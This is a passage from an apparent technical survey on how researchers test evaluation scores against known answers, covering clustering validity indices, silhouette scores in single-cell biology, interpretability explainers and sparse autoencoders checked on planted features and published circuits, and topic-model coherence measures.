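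The silhouette and VRC both selected the eight groups, the best choice available, but Milligan and Cooper's method would count this as a failure and would count selecting the useless three-group result as a success. The method also treats all failures alike. The point-biserial score, which correlates the distance between two items with whether they are in different groups, selected twelve groups with an index of 0.775. The Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the spread of neighbouring groups with the distance between their centres, selected two groups with an index of −0.002. Neither number of groups is correct, but someone studying the wines would learn a lot from the twelve groups and nothing from the two.

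Milligan and Cooper checked for this problem. On their data, the right number of groups nearly always gave the best grouping, so their comparison was fair. The problem arose when later researchers applied the same method to messier data.

### Correlating the score with the truth

Vendramin, Campello and Hruschka (2010), in *Relative clustering validity criteria*, proposed testing a score on all the candidate groupings instead of only the one it rates best. They calculated each candidate's intrinsic score and its agreement with the known groups, then correlated the two across candidates. They compared 40 scores this way on 1,080 datasets. The point-biserial score had the highest correlation in almost all conditions, and the silhouette did well throughout.

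The correlation can show differences between indices that rate the same grouping highest. On one dataset, the silhouette and the Dunn index both rated the true grouping highest, but their correlations with the truth were 0.77 and 0.04. If the algorithm had not found the true grouping, the silhouette would have rated another good one highest, and the Dunn index a much worse one.

But a high correlation can simply reflect which candidate clusterings were compared. If a dataset has two true groups and the candidates have between 2 and 25, nearly all of them have too many groups, and those with the most are usually the worst. A score that simply falls as the number of groups rises will then appear to work well. The Ratkowsky–Lance index behaved this way on one dataset and reached a correlation of 0.93.

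Botta-Dukát's more basic objection is that most users take the top-rated grouping and ignore how the score ranks the rest. On the wine data, the silhouette rated the best available grouping highest, but its correlation with the truth was 0.50 when the candidates had 2 to 15 groups and −0.67 when they had 2 to 100. Botta-Dukát therefore suggests dividing the top-rated grouping's agreement with the known groups by that of the best candidate. This gives 1 for the silhouette and VRC, 0.98 for the point-biserial score and about 0 for Davies–Bouldin. For someone who needs a single grouping, this seems the most sensible of the three measures.

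### The 2025 benchmark

*Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* (Simpson, Campello and Stojanovski, 2025) repeated the 2010 comparison on a larger scale, with 26 scores and eight clustering algorithms. It reused 972 of the old datasets, all with compact, well-separated groups, and generated 16,177 new ones. The new datasets had 2 to 50 groups, 2 to 200 dimensions and up to 1,000 generated items. Some had groups of unequal size, groups that overlapped slightly, or an extra 10% of points scattered at random.

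They also changed the measurements. They combined the rankings from six measures of agreement with the known groups, to avoid depending on one. They correlated ranks instead of raw values, so that a score would not be penalized if it rose with agreement but not in a straight line. They also repeated the calculation separately for candidates with too few and too many groups, which revealed a weakness in the Ratkowsky–Lance index. Its average correlation was 0.89 among candidates with too many groups but −0.26 among those with too few.

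The table gives the results for some of the scores, and its middle columns show how often each score chose the candidate that agreed best with the known groups. WB uses the same two kinds of spread as VRC. Wemmert–Gançarski compares each item's distance to its own centre with its distance to the nearest other centre, much as the relative margin does. DBCV is based on dense regions separated by sparse ones, and CVNN uses each item's nearest neighbours.

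| Score | Best candidate chosen, old data | Best candidate chosen, new data | Mean rank correlation, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 79.6% | 57.2% | 0.69 |
| VRC | 83.2% | 57.1% | 0.66 |
| Wemmert–Gançarski | 81.6% | 55.7% | 0.60 |
| WB | 77.2% | 55.1% | 0.66 |
| DBCV | 79.6% | 54.5% | 0.62 |
| Point-biserial | 64% | 52.3% | 0.66 |
| Davies–Bouldin | 54% | 47.6% | 0.32 |
| Dunn | 63.2% | 39.7% | 0.10 |
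| CVNN | 69% | 20.8% | −0.09 |

Even the best scores failed to pick the best candidate in more than 40% of cases on the new data. Some of these misses were harmless because another candidate was nearly as good. However, Simpson and colleagues had already removed the 11.5% of cases in which no candidate came reasonably close to the known groups. That made sense, since we learn little about a score from how it ranks bad groupings. But if a user has only bad groupings, the procedure will still select one without warning that it is bad.

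Overlap between groups did the most damage, followed by random background points. Both changed the order of the scores, as did how tightly the items in each group were packed. These are the mean rank correlations for the six scores that did best overall:

| Score | All new data | Overlapping groups | Background points | Compact groups | Loose groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
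| WB | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| VRC | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Point-biserial | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| DBCV | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Wemmert–Gançarski | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.53 |

The point-biserial score ranked first of 26 on compact groups but seventh on loose ones. Unequal group sizes hardly changed the ranking. Choosing a score based on such properties would be useful, but the number of dimensions is the only one a user can observe without already knowing the groups.

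The clustering algorithm mattered even more than the data. CDbw had a higher correlation than any other score for groupings from three of the hierarchical methods, reaching 0.88 for one, but its correlation was only 0.44 for groupings from spectral clustering. Users know which algorithm they ran, so they can act on this result. Simpson and colleagues recommend choosing a score that suits the algorithm and consulting several good scores instead of one.

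### Errors in the answer key

The formula used to compare a grouping with the known groups can also be poor. *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?* (Fränti, 2026) reviews the common ones. When group sizes are very unequal, the adjusted Rand index mostly reflects the largest groups. Normalised mutual information was 0.96 for a result with 18 of 100 group centres in the wrong place, but only 0.93 for a correct result on a different dataset.

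Simpson and colleagues tested their own measures of agreement on groupings whose order of quality they knew. They constructed these from the true groups by merging pairs, most similar first, or splitting groups, largest first. All the measures recovered the order perfectly when the number of groups varied. When the number was fixed, the correlations of the six main measures with the known order were between −0.07 and 0.19. These measures depend only on which items share a group, so they do not distinguish between merging two neighbouring groups and merging two distant ones. A low correlation between an intrinsic score and a measure of agreement with the true groups can therefore result from a flaw in either, particularly when all the candidates have the same number of groups.

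### The silhouette in single-cell biology

Biologists who measure gene activity in individual cells often need to combine batches of data from different laboratories or days. Technical differences between batches can hide biological differences between cells. Integration methods therefore give each cell new coordinates, which should mix the batches but keep different cell types apart.

Researchers adapted the silhouette to grade these methods. *sciCAN*, which introduces a method for combining two kinds of single-cell measurement, calculates the silhouette S once with the kind of measurement as the group label and once with the cell type. Good mixing should bring the first S close to zero, so the mixing score is 1 − |S|. Cell types should form separate groups, so their score is (1 + S)/2. The groups are fixed and the score is used to grade the positions of the items, which reverses the usual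 procedure. The score is not purely intrinsic because it uses labels from outside, but the formula and its assumptions are the same.

Adaptations of the silhouette had become the dominant way to judge single-cell integration methods, according to Rautenstrauch and Ohler's preprint, *Metrics matter*. Their 2025 paper, *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, showed that these scores cannot reliably assess either the removal of batch effects or the preservation of biological differences, because single-cell data typically violate the silhouette's assumptions.

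The formula can give a poor result a high score. Suppose there are four batches of the same type of cell, and a method mixes batches 1 and 2 thoroughly in one place and batches 3 and 4 in another place far away. A cell in batch 1 is about as far, on average, from the other cells in its batch as from those in batch 2, so a and b are nearly equal and S is close to zero. The distance to batches 3 and 4 doesn't affect S because the silhouette uses only the nearest other group. The mixing score is therefore close to 1, even though batches 1 and 2 remain completely separate from batches 3 and 4.

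The cell-type score has a different weakness. If cells of one type vary gradually as they mature, accurate coordinates would spread them out along a line, but the silhouette would be higher for a method that squashed them into a ball.

The benchmarks from previous decades could not have revealed this, since they compared different groupings of the same points under the same distance, whereas integration scores compare different positions for the points. *On the Use of Relative Validity Indices for Comparing Clustering Approaches* (Yerbury, Campello and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar trend in clustering itself, where researchers increasingly use these scores to choose how to normalise and represent their data and which distance to use. The rectangle example is a reason to distrust this practice, since its two groupings swapped scores after a change of units.

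### Whose groups count as correct

All these tests assume that the known groups are the right ones. Many studies use real datasets with category labels, such as wines labeled by grape variety, and treat the labels as the correct grouping. But a category need not form a cluster in the measurements, and the same wines might also group sensibly by sweetness or year. A score that rates one of these other groupings highest would fail the test even though the grouping is reasonable.

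Simpson and colleagues accept that a dataset may have several valid groupings and that the best one may depend on how it will be used. They therefore use only generated data, where the groups are the distributions that produced the points. They argue that this matches the idea of a cluster built into most of the scores. This makes the test fair but also narrower. It measures whether a score can identify the kind of group it was designed to identify, not whether anyone needs groups of that kind.

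Another reply is to keep the expert labels but allow more than one set. Botta-Dukát notes, citing Gagolewski and colleagues, that experts can supply alternative reference groupings for the same data. A benchmark can then give credit for a close match with any of them. This removes the unfair failures but makes the test weaker. For the twenty houses on two streets, the benchmark would accept grouping by street or by half, so the weakest link and the relative margin would both pass, and the company with the parcel lockers would still not know which score to use.

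One can also test the groupings in use, without the labels, though this may not distinguish between the scores. Fränti recalls that in older voice-recognition systems, which used clustering as one component, the choice of clustering algorithm made little difference as long as one avoided the worst algorithm and the smallest model.

### Where the scores worked

In the studies with good results, the groups were compact, roughly round and clearly separated under the distance the score used. In 1994, Atlas and Overall compared the best rule from Milligan and Cooper's study with a rule based on repeating the analysis on split samples, and both found the right number of populations when there was essentially no overlap. On the 972 old datasets of Simpson and colleagues, VRC picked the best candidate 83% of the time. WB picked the true groups over versions with some groups merged in 91% of cases,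 and over versions with some groups split in 97%.

Even with clear groups, the worst of the 26 scores picked the best candidate only 12% of the time on the same 972 datasets. The algorithm also had to produce at least one good grouping. Each score only had to choose among a few dozen candidates, which is easier than staying reliable when an algorithm searches for the grouping that maximises the score. These results leave long or curved groups largely untested, because every group in the 2025 benchmark was round.

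## Explanation scores tested against planted and expert answers

Clustering researchers could often check their scores because they had generated the data themselves and knew the right groups. Some interpretability researchers do the same with planted answers. They build a function or dataset whose correct description they know, run an explanation method on it, and compare the method's description with the correct one. Real language models contain no planted answers, so the nearest substitute is a description published by human experts.

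### Planted functions and labelled neurons

For *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built more than 2,000 small functions with known descriptions. Some do arithmetic, some edit strings of letters, and some imitate parts of a language model, for example by rating how closely a word is related to road transport. Some functions include an exception, such as one that returns a country's capital unless the country is in Asia. A language model ran each function on inputs it chose, then described the function. The best system, based on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Its descriptions tended to capture the general behaviour and miss local details.

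The result depended heavily on the grading method. For string functions, GPT-4 wrote both a description and a program. The success rate was 0.23 when the program had to reproduce the function's output exactly, and 0.82 when a second language model used the description to pick out the function's own example from three. Guessing would score 0.33. The two wrong examples came from other randomly chosen functions, so a vague description was often enough. In one run, the road transport function returned 0.98 for "car" and 0.13 for "train", and GPT-4 described it as selective for ground transportation vehicles. That description is too broad because it includes trains, but a choice between "bus", "orchid" and "skiing" would not expose the mistake. Detection scores that use randomly chosen inactive texts have the same weakness.

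*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests a score for explanations, whereas *FIND* tests explainers. The score measures how often a neuron responds more strongly to images generated from its description than to ordinary control images. The test used neurons in the final layer of image classifiers, where each neuron has a known label, such as "coffee mug". Across four classifiers, the true labels scored 0.98 to 0.99 on average and random labels 0.44 to 0.49, where 0.5 is chance.

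This test is fairly easy to pass, because a random label is usually wrong by a wide margin. Passing it doesn't show whether the score would be higher for "coffee mug" than for "mug". The known labels also exist only in the final layer, whereas people need the score for the hidden layers. One method whose descriptions of hidden layers included "white areas" and "similar patterns" scored close to chance there. Kopf and colleagues note that image generators handle such abstract phrases poorly, so a low score may be partly due to the generator.

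### Planted features and reconstruction

Planted answers can also test sparse autoencoders. The usual intrinsic score for an SAE is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − mean of x‖²)

Fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that does no better than always guessing the average. Many researchers have taken a high FVE as a sign that the sparse autoencoder (SAE) found the model's real features, reasoning that a few wrong directions were unlikely to add up to the right activations.

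Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this reasoning in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and made each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE on these activations, giving each the correct dictionary size and average number of active features. For each true feature, they looked for the closest SAE direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

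When all the features were equally common, three of the four types reached an FVE of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, had a direction with a similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. It fixes the number of features that can be active for each input, while the others control the number less strictly. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%.

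In the realistic version, all four types of SAE had an FVE of about 0.71, so the score did not separate the one that found 43% of the features from those that found fewer than a tenth. This is a problem even if a careful researcher would have been suspicious of the score of 0.67, which leaves a third of the variation unexplained.

Part of the reason is that common features dominate the average. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so an SAE can reconstruct much of it without finding the rest. That can't explain the result when all features are equally common. The likelier cause in that case is that many different combinations of 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions add up to nearly the same activation. This resembles the problem with the tiny networks that had hundreds of perfect explanations. *On the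 Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, a theoretical paper from 2025, also concludes that SAEs generally fail to recover all the true features unless those features are extremely sparse.

A larger test gives more mixed evidence about FVE. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) plants 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Korznikov and colleagues ran their four SAE types on this benchmark too, with 20 or 100 active features per input. Recovery here is the average similarity between each true feature and its closest SAE direction.

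| SAE type | FVE, 20 active | Recovery, 20 active | FVE, 100 active | Recovery, 100 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

A high FVE does not guarantee good recovery, since one SAE in this table has an FVE of 0.89 and a recovery of about one half. But FVE and recovery rank the four SAEs in almost the same order, so FVE would have been a good way to choose among them.

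That stops being true with a wider choice of SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso included Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select features one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before selecting the next. These had the best FVE but poor recovery. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs' FVE rose while their recovery fell, apparently because the more flexible selection could exploit accidental overlaps between features. Matryoshka SAEs had poor FVE but the best recovery.

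Matryoshka SAEs thus came last for recovery in one study and first in the other, on the same benchmark. The studies used different settings and defined recovery differently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso paired each SAE direction with a different true feature, while Korznikov and colleagues let several true features share a direction. A recovery figure always depends on how one matches directions to features, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. Clustering researchers had the same difficulty with their measures of agreement.

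Artificial features also differ from real ones in ways that aren't fully known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE's failure on them is still informative, because the benchmark is built to satisfy the main assumption behind SAEs, that features are linear directions. Success is harder to interpret because TopK's advantage may not carry over to real models. In those models, Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK SAEs with partly random, frozen components did nearly as well as fully trained ones.

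Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used planted features to test another score, spurious correlation removal (SCR). SCR starts from a deliberately biased classifier, such as one trained on data in which all the doctors are men, and measures how much switching off the SAE features most associated with gender reduces the bias. When many features were switched off, SCR was negatively correlated with the SAE's true quality. Chanin could not test automated interpretability scores this way because the planted features are random directions, which have no meaning in words and so no correct description. These experiments therefore provide a lot of evidence about reconstruction but none about whether simulation or detection scores pick out the right explanation.

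### An agent tested against published circuits

Reference descriptions for parts of real language models have to come from other researchers. The most detailed ones describe circuits, the parts of a network that together carry out a particular task. Most of these parts are attention heads, which let the model collect information from earlier tokens while it processes the current one. A head's KQ weights determine which tokens it attends to, and its OV weights determine what it passes on from them. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

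The best-known circuit completes sentences such as "Mary and John were out shopping, and John bought a drink for". The model should answer "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). According to Wang and colleagues' 2022 analysis, some attention heads in GPT-2 Small detect that "John" appears twice. S-inhibition heads use this to steer later heads away from "John". Name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the end of the sentence.

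Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested whether an AI agent could produce such analyses. They took six from the literature. (MLPs are the other main component of a language model, and process each token separately.)

| Task | What the model must supply | Model | Circuit | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | The name of the recipient | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
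| IOI | The name of the recipient | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-Than | An end year later than the start year | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Acronyms | The third letter of an acronym | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Colored Objects | The colour of an object in a list | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity Tracking | The object in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, received 20 example prompts and a list of the circuit's components, and studied one component at a time. It could look up which tokens a head attended to, translate the head's output into next-word predictions, or replace that output with the head's output on another prompt and see how the model's answer changed. In each round, it interpreted the latest results, proposed several hypotheses and chose new experiments. It used about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then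 grouped the components by their descriptions.

For example, the agent saw that head 9.9 in the IOI circuit attended to the person who was not giving anything. It tried sentences with other verbs, such as "talked to", and reversed the order of the names. It concluded that the head promotes the likely recipient, the person who has not acted. This fits the published description of 9.9 as a name mover.

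For comparison, a one-shot system gave Claude the results of a fixed set of experiments and asked it for a description straight away. GPT-5 graded both systems by matching each description to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. Haklay and colleagues also paired the systems' groups with the experts' groups in the most favourable way and measured how far they agreed.

Both systems did fairly well but did not consistently match the experts, and the agent did about as well as the one-shot system. The matching test is lenient. Each circuit has only two to seven published descriptions, so a random guess would be right between a seventh and half of the time, and a description can match the right entry while getting its details wrong.

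### Problems with the expert answers

Some disagreements cast doubt on the reference. The published analysis of the Pythia circuit calls head 2.6 a previous-token head, meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 passages of general text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label describes the head's role in one task, so this result doesn't quite refute it, but anyone who used the label to predict the head's behaviour elsewhere would often be wrong.

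In the Entity Tracking task, the experts described 40 heads as value fetchers, which attend to the object in the right box and copy it. Haklay and colleagues measured how often each head attended most strongly to that object over 500 examples. The rates ranged from 2% to 90%, and only 12 of the 40 heads did so in more than half the examples. When head 24.5's output was translated into words, the top prediction was a wrong object from the prompt in 66% of cases. The group may still be real, since a head can contribute to fetching without doing it reliably, but the description fits many of its members poorly.

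The systems may also have already known the answers. Asked about the IOI circuit without running any experiments, Claude correctly listed the members of four of the six published groups by layer and number. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit, with more mistakes. This was easy to miss in the systems' normal work because Claude did not mention recognising the task, most of its explanations avoided the published terms, and its answers were imperfect even though it knew the findings. Claude did not recognise the Entity Tracking study, but it could still guess roughly how such a circuit would work, and a good guess earns the same credit as a discovery made through experiments.

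To find out how much the systems relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results of the IOI experiments with scrambled copies. A system that only recited the published answer would do equally well however much scrambled data they added. Both systems got much worse once the scrambled part exceeded 70%, so they were using the evidence. Below that level their accuracy hardly changed. The systems may have filled the gaps from memory, or the real pattern may have remained visible because it recurred across prompts while the scrambled values did not.

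Planted functions avoid most of these problems because a researcher can generate new ones that no model has seen and write down exactly what they do, though they are less realistic. Expert descriptions concern real models, but they contain errors and an AI system may have read them, so high agreement with them is hard to interpret.

### A silhouette score from swapped heads

Haklay and colleagues proposed an intrinsic score. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They swap the two heads' KQ weights, measure how much the model's next-token predictions change, and then do the same with the OV weights.

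They measure the change with the Jensen–Shannon distance. Let P be the model's original probabilities for the next token, Q the probabilities after the swap, and M the average of the two. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

and the Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of this quantity. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no token in common. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1, and a KQ swap changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. M is then 0.75 and 0.25, JSD is about 0.09, and the distance is about 0.30. The distance between two heads is the average for the two swaps:

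distance = ½ (√JSD for the KQ swap + √JSD for the OV swap)

If the OV swap gave 0.10, these two heads would be 0.20 apart. Haklay and colleagues calculated this distance for every pair of heads in a circuit, using 40 examples of the task, and then computed the average silhouette score of each grouping. A head with an average distance of 0.20 to its own group and 0.25 to the nearest other group would have a silhouette score of 0.20.

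This distance is better justified than most because it comes from the model's behaviour rather than from a choice of units, as in the rectangle example. The base of the logarithm doesn't matter either, because changing it multiplies every distance by the same number.

The table gives silhouette scores for random groupings, the experts' groupings and those of the two AI systems, which each produced fifteen groupings per task. The last column is Kendall's rank correlation between a grouping's silhouette score and its agreement with the experts' groups. It is 1 if the two measures always rank groupings in the same order and 0 if they agree on the order of two groupings as often as they disagree.

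| Task | Random | Expert | Agentic, mean | Agentic, best | One-shot, mean | One-shot, best | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI (GPT-2 Small) | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.739 |
| IOI (Pythia-160M) | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.034 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.506 |
| Colored Objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.318 |
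| Entity Tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 | 0.378 |

The score separates the experts' groupings from random ones on every task. Random groupings score well below zero because the silhouette compares a head's own group with the nearest other group, which is often closer by chance. Even the experts' groupings score low by the usual standards of clustering, and barely above zero on Colored Objects.

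Telling good groupings from slightly better ones is harder. If there are no ties, a rank correlation of 0.739 means that the silhouette and the agreement with experts rank about 87% of pairs of groupings in the same order. The share is about two thirds for Colored Objects and Entity Tracking, and 52% for the Pythia circuit, where chance would give 50%. Haklay and colleagues suggest using the score to choose the most coherent of several runs. This would have worked well for IOI in GPT-2 Small but hardly at all for the same task in Pythia, and a researcher with a new circuit can't tell in advance which case applies.

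Flaws in the score may not fully explain the poor result for Pythia. Four of the seven expert groups for that circuit contain a single head, and the usual convention gives such a head a silhouette of zero, whatever it does. One of the four is head 2.6, the doubtful previous-token head. Because the expert grouping has known faults, we can't tell from the correlation whether the score or the grouping is wrong when they disagree.

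### What the swap score leaves out

The score measures only the grouping. Swapping the descriptions of the name movers and the S-inhibition heads would leave the silhouette unchanged but make every prediction based on those descriptions wrong. In Entity Tracking, the experts' groups have one of the higher scores in the table, 0.17, but the experts' description of the largest group fits many of its members poorly. The wording matters at least as much as the grouping for understanding in the sense used here, because people need the wording to predict what a head will do.

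It also covers only attention heads, which is probably why Greater-Than is missing from the results. The experts put its four MLPs in one group and its eight heads in another, so without the MLPs there is no second group to compare with. The silhouette also requires every head to belong to exactly one group, but the experts listed head 11.23 in three of the four Entity Tracking groups.

The distance can mislead in both directions. Two heads with quite different functions will seem interchangeable if neither affects the output much, because swapping them changes little. Two heads with the same function in distant layers may seem different, because each head's weights have adapted to the inputs of its own layer.

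On Acronyms, the best machine grouping scored 0.30 and the experts' grouping scored 0.16. The machines may have improved on the experts, which is plausible given the faults in other published analyses, or the score may have reflected something besides shared function. The experts put one of the eight heads in a group of its own, as a bridge between two other groups. By the usual convention, a head alone in its group adds nothing to the average, so a grouping that merges it with similar-looking heads could score higher even if the experts were right about its role. The comparison is also between the best of fifteen machine attempts and a single expert grouping. Neither system's average exceeded the experts' score on any task.

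The silhouette is the measure in dispute, so it can't settle which reading is right, but an experiment on the disputed heads could. For example, the best machine grouping might put the bridge head with the heads that copy letters into the acronym. If that grouping is right, the bridge head should attend to the right capital letter in new phrases and promote that letter as the answer. If the experts are right, the bridge head instead passes information to the copying heads, so removing it should change what those heads do.

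## Topic-model scores tested against human readers

No archive comes with a correct list of its themes, so researchers have mostly tested topic-model scores by checking whether readers can make sense of the topics that score highly.

In latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the best-known kind of topic model, each topic gives every word in the vocabulary a probability, and each document is a mixture of topics. A news report on a hospital strike might be 60% health and 40% labour. Users normally see only the ten or so most probable words of each topic (the word lists described earlier) and the documents in which it is strongest. Social scientists and historians use this output to sort collections too large to read, for example to measure whether politicians talk more about healthcare after a drug company donates to them.

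### The word that doesn't belong

In the 2000s, researchers often graded topic models by held-out likelihood. They fitted a model to part of a collection of documents and calculated the probability it gave to the words in the rest. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) compared this score with readers' judgements on two tasks.

In word intrusion, a participant sees six words in random order. Five are a topic's most probable words. The other, the intruder, is improbable in that topic but probable in a different one, so it doesn't stand out just by being rare. Most people quickly find "apple" among dog, cat, horse, pig and cow. If the topic's own words have nothing in common, people can only guess, with a one-in-six chance of being right. The share of participants who find the intruder measures how coherent the topic is.

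Topic intrusion tests whether the model has assigned sensible topics to a document. The participant reads a title and the first few sentences, then sees four topics, each as a list of eight words. Three are the document's strongest topics according to the model, and the participant has to find the fourth, the intruder. The score compares the share of the document that the model gives to the intruder with the share it gives to the topic the participant chose. If these are 1% and 20%, the score is log(0.01/0.20), or about −3. A correct choice scores 0.

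Chang and colleagues fitted LDA and two related models, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, did each task. In one LDA topic, seven of the eight picked "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had grouped that word with "committee", "legislation", "proposal" and "republican".

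The correlated topic model, one of the related models, allows for topics that tend to occur together. It usually predicted unseen documents best, but readers did worst on its topics. Across all the models, readers were slightly less successful at word intrusion when likelihood was higher. This can happen because likelihood depends only on how well a model predicts words, and a model can improve its predictions by dividing themes more finely than readers find useful. The task may also have been unfair to the correlated model, because an intruder from a neighbouring topic is harder to spot if the topics overlap.

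### Coherence and the models of the day

Coherence became the usual replacement because it agreed with people's judgments in several studies. In *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence*, Newman, Lau and colleagues (2010) asked nine people to use a three-point scale to rate 237 LDA topics from news articles and books. One criterion was whether the raters could imagine using the topic to search for documents. Newman and colleagues then compared the ratings with 15 automatic scores.

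The most consistent score was pointwise mutual information (PMI), the numerator of the NPMI formula, calculated from ten-word windows in Wikipedia. Its rank correlation with the ratings was between 0.74 and 0.78, about the same as a single rater's correlation with the other raters, which was between 0.73 and 0.82. A score based on the titles of Google search results did better than PMI on the news topics, at 0.80, but reached only 0.51 on the books, so a test on news alone would have favored the less consistent score.

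In *Optimizing Semantic Coherence in Topic Models* (2011), Mimno, Wallach and colleagues asked two experts from the US National Institutes of Health to judge 148 topics from medical abstracts. The experts rated 90 good, 21 intermediate and 37 bad. A coherence score based on how often a topic's words appeared in the same abstract separated the good topics from the rest with an area under the ROC curve of 0.87, where guessing would give 0.5. PMI reached only 0.64 on these topics, an early sign that good results on one collection might not carry over to another.

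Later researchers relied most on *Machine Reading Tea Leaves* (Lau, Newman and Baldwin, 2014), which collected new ratings for the topics of Chang and colleagues and introduced NPMI as a coherence score. When Lau and colleagues averaged over each model's topics, NPMI correlated with the ratings at 0.90 for Wikipedia and 0.98 for news. For single topics, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.74, still slightly higher than one rater's correlation with the others.

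The figures of 0.90 and 0.98 are less certain than they look because each is based on only nine models. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.90 from nine points has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.59 to 0.98. The nine models were also just three kinds at three sizes each, so they covered little of the range of models to which the score would later be applied.

In *Exploring the Space of Topic Coherence Measures* (2015), Röder, Both and Hinneburg split existing coherence scores into components and recombined them. Some new combinations agreed with human ratings better than any existing score. One of them, C_v, became a popular alternative to NPMI. It represents each top word by its NPMI with the other top words, then measures how similar these representations are.

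### A new generation of models

By 2021, much new research concerned neural topic models. These use neural networks and often word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 40 papers that introduced such models. All 40 claimed better coherence than earlier models, but none included a systematic evaluation by people. Only 10 stated which text they used to count co-occurrences, and only 5 tuned all the models they compared. Several calculated NPMI over whole documents, a version of the score that nobody had validated.

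To run the missing experiment, Hoyle and colleagues then trained LDA and two neural models, Dirichlet-VAE and the Embedded Topic Model, on Wikipedia articles and on about 15% of a *New York Times* archive. They tried 164 settings for each kind of model and kept the version with the highest NPMI. Each model produced 50 topics per dataset, for a total of 150 per dataset. At least 15 people judged each topic in each of two tasks, word intrusion and a three-point rating.

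Dirichlet-VAE had clearly the best NPMI score, and LDA was clearly second. In the human tests, Dirichlet-VAE did better on word intrusion, but LDA did better on ratings. The differences in the human results were also small. Average ratings were between 2.5 and 2.8 out of 3, and people found the intruder 70% to 80% of the time.

Correlations for single topics were lower than in 2014. The NPMI scores in the table were all calculated from a large archive of the same kind of text that the topics came from.

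| Human task | Source of topics | Lau and colleagues | Hoyle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Wikipedia | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Rating | *New York Times* | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Word intrusion | Wikipedia | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Word intrusion | *New York Times* | 0.63 | 0.27 |

The older figures are Pearson correlations and the newer ones are rank correlations. Lau and colleagues note that rank correlations are higher on this task, so the real drop may be larger than the table shows.

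Hoyle and colleagues tested how often coherence scores would mislead someone choosing between models. They repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics and treated them as the output of two models. When NPMI differed significantly between the sets, people's judgements showed no meaningful difference in 31% to 48% of cases, depending on the dataset, the task and the reference text. C_v did better, at 19% to 45%. Both scores also missed differences that people found. When there was no significant difference in NPMI, there was one in people's judgements in 47% to 78% of cases. All the topics came from the same pool, so these rates probably apply less well to comparing a good model with a terrible one than to comparing models of similar quality, which is the comparison most papers on new models report.

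### Why the validation expired

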